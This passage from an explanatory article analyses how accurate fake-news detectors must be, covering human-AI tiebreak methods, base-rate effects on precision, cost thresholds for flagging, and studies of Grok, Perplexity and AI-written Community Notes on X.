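The same team's earlier study, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), found that using a chatbot left people's unaided accuracy unchanged. Its 80 participants went from about 60% accuracy to 90% with the chatbot, then back to 60% on new items without it.

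MIT News also quotes the researchers' advice that a chatbot should ask questions rather than give answers, but the evidence for this is weak. In the four-week study, guided questions correlated with later unaided accuracy on fake items at 0.29, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers examined up to 21 conversation strategies, so chance could easily produce one such result. They also sorted participants into five types, including "dependency developers" (21%) and "growing skeptics" (12%), but the paper illustrates both with the same person's comments.

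### Trust in machines and trust in people

People may give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, which they revised in February 2026, measured this with 87 students at the University of Osaka. The students estimated what percentage of each of 30 Japanese news articles a person had written, with a language model having written the rest. They then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own. The researchers calculated the weight of advice:

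$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it. The average weight was 0.59 for advice from ChatGPT and 0.33 for advice from other students, although the two sources were almost equally accurate (0.721 and 0.719, where 1 is perfect).

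The students were judging authorship, so they might rely less on ChatGPT when judging whether a story is false. In new sessions in 2025, students gave linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's and 0.32 for other students'.

People also say they trust AI and human fact-checkers about equally. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 Americans social media posts with verdicts attributed to either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Some verdicts came with contradicting evidence, some pointed to suspicious wording and some had no explanation. People thought of AI as objective and accurate but lacking human judgment, and these views offset each other in their effect on trust, according to a Penn State news article, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026). They also preferred some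 explanation to none.

With 291 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Trust is also a poor measure of whether a detector helps, because people can trust a wrong verdict.

The Osaka students who saw ChatGPT's advice improved from 0.703 to 0.734, and their final estimates were better than the advice itself. When two estimates are wrong in different directions, a number between them can be closer to the truth than either. A reader who has to choose between "real" and "fake" can't choose a point in between, but a third judgment can settle the disagreement.

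### Letting a second person break ties

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which people never see the detector's verdict. One person and the detector classify a story separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person classifies the story, also without advice, and that person's answer is final.

Suppose each person is right with probability $p_H$, the detector is right with probability $p_{AI}$, and their mistakes are unrelated. The final answer can be right in three ways:

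- The person and the detector are both right, with probability $p_H p_{AI}$.
- The person is right, the detector is wrong, and the tiebreaker is right, with probability $p_H(1-p_{AI})p_H$.
- The person is wrong, the detector is right, and the tiebreaker is right, with probability $(1-p_H)p_{AI}\,p_H$.

Adding these gives the accuracy of the method:

$$P = p_H p_{AI} + p_H^2(1-p_{AI}) + p_H p_{AI}(1-p_H)$$

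If people are right 70% of the time and a detector 74%, roughly the scores in the Michigan study of serious news, the method is right on 0.518 + 0.127 + 0.155, or about 80%, of stories. It needs a second person only when the first person and the detector disagree, which happens on 0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.74, or about 40%, of stories, so it uses 1.4 people per story on average. A majority vote of three such people would be right 78% of the time and would use 2.4 people per story, even if the third voted only when the other two disagreed.

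Showing the verdict to one person works less well because people are poor at telling good advice from bad. Across the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the machine adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. At those rates, a person with 70% accuracy who sees the verdicts of a 74% detector would end up at

$$0.518 + 0.7 \times 0.26 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.74 \times 0.34 \approx 0.74$$

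which is no better than the detector alone. Tafur and Sarkar's participants took more advice, at about 47% when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart was nearly the same, though, with a d′ of about 0.4 in both cases.

Berger and colleagues compared the tiebreak method with AI advice on ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments. The tiebreak method was more accurate in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (interval 3.7 to 5.3). In disagreements where the machine was right, tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who saw its advice. They rejected its mistakes less often (47% compared with 80%), but the machine was right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses.

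These results come from recombining judgments that people had already made, not from testing the method in practice. Most of the datasets cover subjects other than news, such as skin cancer, colonoscopies and predictions of rearrest. On the one news dataset, DeVerna and colleagues' 40 headlines, the method's advantage was 3.0 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 9.9. People and ChatGPT disagreed in 48% of cases. The analysis counted every "unsure" answer as wrong, which made ChatGPT only 52% accurate. The method's advantage for fake news is therefore plausible but unproven.

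The formula also shows when to leave people out. The tiebreak method is more accurate than the detector alone only if

$$p_{AI} < \frac{p_H^2}{p_H^2 + (1-p_H)^2}$$

If people are 70% accurate, the tiebreak method does worse than the detector alone once the detector is more than about 84% accurate, because tiebreakers overrule it too often. In the most extreme of the ten datasets, people were 51% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and the detector was 87% accurate, so the formula predicts only about 69% accuracy for the tiebreak method. Telling people the detector's verdict and how accurate it was worked better than the tiebreak by 6 points.

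A more accurate tiebreaker raises the limit. If a professional who is right 85% of the time settled the disagreements in the 70% and 74% example, accuracy would rise from 80% to 86%, and the professional would have to check only two stories in five. This assumes the professional is as accurate on disputed stories as on others, which may be optimistic.

### When people and detectors make the same mistakes

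The 80% figure depends on the first person's mistakes being unrelated to the detector's. In that case, both will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.26, or about 8%, of stories. Nobody catches these mistakes, because the tiebreaker only judges stories on which the two disagree. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 15% of stories, with the same individual accuracies. They then disagree on only 26% of stories, which makes the method look more efficient and decisive, but its accuracy falls to 77% if the tiebreaker is right on about 70% of the disputed stories.

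Mistakes that people share cause a different problem. Suppose the detector in the earlier example of 80 ordinary and 20 deceptive stories is 74% accurate on both kinds.

| | Ordinary stories | Deceptive stories | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| Detector alone | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Tiebreak method | 91% | 14% | 76% |

The detector is right about most of the deceptive stories, which are the ones readers need the most help with, but two people usually outvote it. Even a detector that was perfect on deceptive stories would raise the method's accuracy on them to only 19%.

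*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, analyzes how shared errors affect the tiebreak method. If mistakes are unrelated, the method beats a three-person vote whenever the detector is more accurate than the average person. If people agree closely with one another but not with the detector, the method can beat the vote even when the detector is slightly less accurate than they are. If everyone's answers are highly correlated, no combination of accuracies lets the method beat both the vote and the detector alone.

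Earlier research cited in the companion paper suggests that people's judgments usually resemble other people's more than a machine's. The Boise State study is inconclusive about how much people's mistakes on fake news overlap with a detector's. Its classifier misjudged 38% of the text excerpts that students found hard, compared with 29% of all excerpts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

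## What accuracy a detector needs before it is used

The University of Michigan press release on the 2017 detector proposed two uses. A news or social media site could show readers an estimate of each story's trustworthiness, or its staff could use the detector to pick out suspicious stories for review. The release supported both with the same evidence, that the detector scored slightly higher than a person. But the two uses need very different levels of accuracy, and a detector can match people without being accurate enough for either.

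A detector that outperforms people isn't necessarily accurate enough to use. The Penn State students were about 57% accurate, so a detector could do better than they did and still get two stories in five wrong. But nobody checks most articles online, so a detector that does worse than a professional may still be better than no check.

Two readers can also be equally accurate on a test but not equally suited to a job. On a balanced test, Reader A caught 80% of fakes and rejected 50% of true items, while Reader B caught 50% and rejected 20%, so both were 65% accurate. Suppose each now screens 10,000 articles for a site, 100 of them fake. A rejects 4,950 real articles and misses 20 fakes, while B rejects 1,980 and misses 50. A is the better screener only if a missed fake does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. B is better if it does between about 40 and 99 times as much. Below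 about 40, the site should use neither, because B's wrong rejections would do more harm than the 50 fakes B catches.

### What a sound human baseline requires

A human baseline is most useful when people would otherwise do the detector's job. Even then, readers can't interpret the baseline without knowing who the people were and how they worked, and researchers often leave this out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit.

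*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the testing conditions, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. The same reporting rules would suit fake news studies equally well.

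People and the detector should label the same articles, see the same parts of them and have the same access to search. Comparing a detector that can search with readers working from memory can still be useful, but any difference in accuracy may come from the search rather than from better judgment.

Two annotators are too few to estimate readers' average accuracy. If readers' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is 7 points with two readers and 1.4 points with 50. Each reader needs to judge only part of the set.

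The number of stories depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For a paired test with an 80% chance of finding a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, they need about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

stories, where $D$ is the share of stories on which exactly one of the two sides is right. If $D$ is 30%, as it was for the two Michigan volunteers, a 10-point lead takes about 230 stories and a 3-point lead about 2,600.

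Researchers should also state how much they paid participants and for what. Rewards for accuracy improved judgments of true headlines in one of the experiments described earlier but didn't help in another, so readers can't assume that unpaid volunteers did their best or that paying them would have helped. Results by domain matter because the site using the detector will have its own mix of subjects. An average over seven topics would have hidden that the students in Shephard and colleagues' study believed fake health items more often than real ones.

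Most experiments also show people a far larger share of fakes than a news site would. *The news we use* (Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 881 psychological studies, 542 of which showed people both real and fake news. Of these, 315 used equal numbers of each, the most common choice, and only 71 consistently used more real news than fake. A recall or false positive rate from a balanced test may not hold when fakes are rare, because people probably reject more items when they expect half to be false.

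### When one article in a hundred is fake

Suppose a site runs a detector over 10,000 articles, of which 100 are fake. The detector catches 74% of the fake articles and flags 26% of the real ones. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake articles, it would be 74% accurate, like the Michigan classifier on serious news.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | 74 | 26 | 100 |
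| Real articles | 2,574 | 7,326 | 9,900 |

Only 74 of the 2,648 flagged articles are fake, a precision of 2.8%. An annotator who correctly classified 71% of fake articles and 71% of real ones would have a precision of 2.4%. The algorithm's three-point lead in accuracy, which led to headlines about it outperforming people, becomes a lead of less than half a point in precision. Flags from either the annotator or the algorithm are too unreliable to believe without checking.

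People who expect most of the flags to be right because the detector is 74% accurate are committing the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. They ignore how rare fakes are. With prevalence $p$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the formula, which also appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), is

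$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

For half the flags to be right, the detector must flag as many real articles as fake ones, so its false positive rate must be $F = pR/(1-p)$. With 1% prevalence and 74% recall, that is about 0.75%. The detector could wrongly flag only about 74 of the 9,900 real articles, instead of 2,574.

A stricter cutoff would not make this detector accurate enough. On the bell-curve model, raising the cutoff until the false positive rate fell to 0.75% would cut recall to about 13%, and precision would still be under 15%. At a cutoff high enough for 50% precision, the detector would catch about 0.4% of the fakes. Keeping recall at 74% with a false positive rate of 0.75% requires a d′ of about 3.1. This detector's d′ is 1.3, and the average reader's is roughly 1 in large headline experiments.

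A detector can score well on a research dataset even when many of its flags are wrong. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma's selected classifier had an AUC of 0.987 on unfamiliar subjects, but about 30% of its flags were wrong in a test set where 12% of the articles were fake. If only 1% of articles were fake, the same recall and false positive rate would make about 85% of its flags wrong. AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common fake articles are. Verma recommends reporting average precision, which does depend on it, along with the cutoff used.

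Language models may come closer to the accuracy a detector needs. In Lai's study, Gemini 3 Flash had a false positive rate of 0.8% on hard news, though its recall is unknown.

### How common fake news is

Estimates of the prevalence of fake news range from a fraction of 1% to a quarter of what people see, largely because researchers count different things. According to *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem* (2020), fake news made up about 1% of the news Americans consumed, or 0.15% of everything they watched and read each day.

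The definition of fake news matters even more. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work that tabulates prevalence studies, includes one on Facebook links about vaccines in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 0.3% of 2.7 billion views, while links to sites with poor reliability ratings received 5.1%. The 0.3% leaves out false stories that nobody checked, and the 5.1% includes true stories from poorly rated sites.

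Some studies in the same table count people instead of articles. In one, 26.2% of 1,151 Americans visited at least one fake news site during five weeks in the autumn of 2020. That number can't go into the precision formula, because someone who opened one fake story counts as much as someone who opened a hundred. In a study of 140,000 Americans' browsing in 2018, 1% of them accounted for 65.3% of all visits to pages on fake news sites. Those readers open many more fakes than average, so if a browser tool warned them, a larger share of its warnings would be right.

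Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives the highest recent estimates of misinformation levels. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and professional fact-checkers labelled the sample. The last column below gives the calculated precision of the 74% detector at each platform's level of misinformation, assuming its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

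| Platform | Misinformation | Also counting borderline and abusive posts | Precision of the 74% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 4.1% | 3% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 16.2% | 19% |
| X | 10.6% | 31.8% | 25% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 27.0% | 29% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 33.6% | 33% |
| TikTok | 25.0% | 43.2% | 49% |

The share of fabricated news stories in an ordinary feed must be much lower than these figures, including the quarter for TikTok. Science Feedback sampled only posts that matched search terms on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration or national politics, and half of the terms were either ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of misinformation ("climate scam"). It then used a language model to remove gossip, entertainment and sport, and left humour and satire out of the calculation. It also counted any false or misleading claim that could cause public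 harm, such as false health advice, whether or not the post looked like a news report.

No single estimate of prevalence will therefore suit every detector. A site needs to measure how common fake news is in the stream it plans to screen, using the same definition of fake news as the detector's training labels.

### Weighing a wrong flag against a missed fake

The precision a detector needs depends on what happens to the articles it flags. Suppose an article has a probability $q$ of being fake. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of flagging a real article and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a fake one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the article then has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $q\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

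$$q > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

The threshold is 50% if a wrong flag and a missed fake are equally bad, 95% if a wrong flag is 19 times as bad as a missed fake, and 2% if a missed fake is 49 times as bad as a wrong flag.

If a detector only answers "fake" or "real", every article it flags has the same estimated probability of being fake, which is the detector's precision. A detector that gives scores allows finer decisions, but only if the scores are accurate probabilities for the site's own articles. If half the articles in its training set were fake, its scores will be far too high on a site where fakes are rare. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that an article is fake when half of all articles are. If only 1% are fake, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the probability is about 16%.

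### The same detector in three jobs

Picking articles for people to review is the easiest of the three jobs. A wrong flag wastes some of a reviewer's time, but the article stays online. If reviewers check all 2,648 articles that the 74% detector flags, they review about 36 articles for every fake they find, compared with 100 if they choose at random. At $0.90 an article, the price of the ten-person crowd in the Facebook study, each fake costs about $32 to find instead of $90. The detector is worth using if finding a fake is worth more than $32.

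Reviewers with less time can start with the articles the detector rates most suspicious. On the bell-curve model, the 100 it rates highest would include about 14 fakes, compared with one in a random 100. Reviewers should also favour articles with large audiences. A popular fake does more damage than an obscure one but takes no longer to check, so popular articles are worth checking even when they are less likely to be fake.

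Human review doesn't remove the prevalence problem. Suppose a fact-checker who is right about 85% of both real and fake articles reviews every flag. The fact-checker correctly confirms 63 of the 74 fakes but wrongly confirms 386 real articles as fake, so 86% of the confirmed flags are still wrong. If a second, equally accurate fact-checker rechecks the confirmed flags and makes independent mistakes, about half of the flags both confirm are wrong. Professionals probably do better than 85% on ordinary true stories, but a site that acts on one reviewer's verdict should measure how often that reviewer calls real news fake.

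A wrong flag can also spread without being approved. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft fact-check on X about protest footage that MSNBC had shown. Only some users could see the draft, and X's system never approved it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz posted about it. The draft was wrong, because the footage was from the protest in question.

Warning readers takes much higher precision. In Tafur and Sarkar's experiment, wrong verdicts hurt people's accuracy about as much as correct ones helped it. If those effects measure the harm and benefit of warnings, the two are about equal, and more than half of warnings should be correct. The 74% detector falls just short of that at TikTok's level of misinformation. If only 1% of articles were fake, it would wrongly flag 35 real articles for every fake it caught. Readers might learn to ignore such warnings, which would limit the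 harm but also make the correct ones useless.

Removal requires the most accuracy because readers can't see the article and disagree with the verdict. If removing a true report is 19 times as bad as leaving a fake online, at least 95% of removals must be right. The 74% detector would achieve that only if about 87% of the articles it screened were fake. If only 1% were fake and its recall stayed the same, its false positive rate would have to be at most about 0.04%, or about four of the 9,900 real articles in every 10,000.

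Most test sets are too small to show that a detector meets this standard. If a detector makes no mistakes on $n$ real articles, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.75%, a detector must classify at least 400 real articles with no errors, and to show that it is below 0.04%, about 7,500. The Michigan team's six-domain set has 240 real articles.

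The figure of 19 is only an illustration. Someone who worries most about censorship might choose 1,000, and someone dealing with false instructions during an epidemic might choose less than one. A human baseline can't determine the figure, because how accurately people judge news doesn't affect how bad each mistake is.

### What happens on X

X is a useful place to study automatic checkers because much of their use there is public. Users can tag the chatbots Grok and Perplexity under a post and ask whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

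Fact-checkers also rated a sample of 100 posts. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, which is 6 to 10 points higher. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly came closer, and their agreement rates did not differ significantly from that of the fact-checkers. All of these models are from 2025, and both companies have since had time to improve them.

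When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one was wrong if the claim was clearly true or false. Breaking news seems especially difficult. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers.

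If errors are judged by the harm they do, a wrong answer from Grok matters less than a wrong public label, because few people usually see it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges and found that the replies typically reached small audiences. But 76.8% of users had asked Grok only once, so most had little chance to learn when to trust it.

AI-written Community Notes work differently, because volunteers decide whether anyone else sees them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system they run at X. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that volunteers rated helpful enough to show publicly.

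The first stage of that writer is similar to the 74% detector. From the largest feed, which had 682,889 posts in four weeks, a model picks posts that seem likely to earn a helpful note. It passed only 17% of the posts but kept 76% of those that had earned a helpful note from a human writer. Such a filter would be far too inaccurate to decide which posts to remove, but here it only decides which posts to examine further. Language models then drafted notes for 76,787 posts, further filters let through notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946. The team also uses stricter cutoffs on the larger feeds, where misleading posts are rarer and the same cutoff would give lower precision.

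Whether AI notes are better than human ones depends on which notes researchers compare. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that raters approved 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared notes from their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts, and raters approved 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

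Timing explains at least part of the reversal. AI writers had to wait until enough users had reported a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. Li and Bakker therefore also compared ratings from people who had judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post, which is close to the paired test that a sound baseline needs. The AI notes had a real but small advantage among these raters, who scored the two equally in 71.0% of cases, preferred the AI note in 15.8% and preferred the human one in 13.2%.

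Critics of the AI notes were more likely than critics of the human notes to say that no note was needed (36.6% compared with 25.7%), frequently because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Critics called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often. The AI writer's main weakness was therefore adding notes where none were needed, a kind of false positive that would not show up in a test that used only news stories and excluded satire.

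### What requests and ratings leave out

Users choose what to ask Grok about, so the data contain only posts that somebody thought worth checking. They leave out convincing fakes that nobody questions, which are the ones a detector would be most useful for. The requests therefore can't show what share of all fakes a bot would catch, or how often it would reject the ordinary true stories that people don't bother to ask about. The selection is also politically uneven, since Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans.

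The public Community Notes data have a similar gap, with no notes on posts that an AI writer classified as accurate. The R Street Institute points out that X lets AI writers submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading. A "helpful" rating shows that people who usually disagree both liked a note, but the note could still be wrong.

Using an automated checker can also change how much checking people do. A study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, reported by the news site Indicator, found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings on X's Community Notes all fell below what the previous trend predicted in the three months after Grok's launch. Something else may have caused the decline, but if Grok did, its accuracy alone would overstate its benefit, because some of its answers replaced checks that volunteers would have made. In February 2026, X introduced notes that Grok drafts and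 volunteers refine, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

To measure how many fakes a detector misses, fact-checkers need to label a random sample of posts without seeing the detector's verdicts. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 labelled articles would contain about 100 fakes, enough to measure a recall of 74% to within about 9 points either way. At half an hour each, the labelling would take 5,000 hours. Checking only a sample of the articles that the detector didn't flag would save some time, but the sample would still have to be large because only about one in 280 of those articles would be fake. Fewer labels are needed where falsehoods are common. Science Feedback's fact-checkers have already labelled up to 12,000 randomly drawn posts, and running a detector on those would give its recall and false positive rate for misinformation on each platform, though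 not for fabricated news alone.
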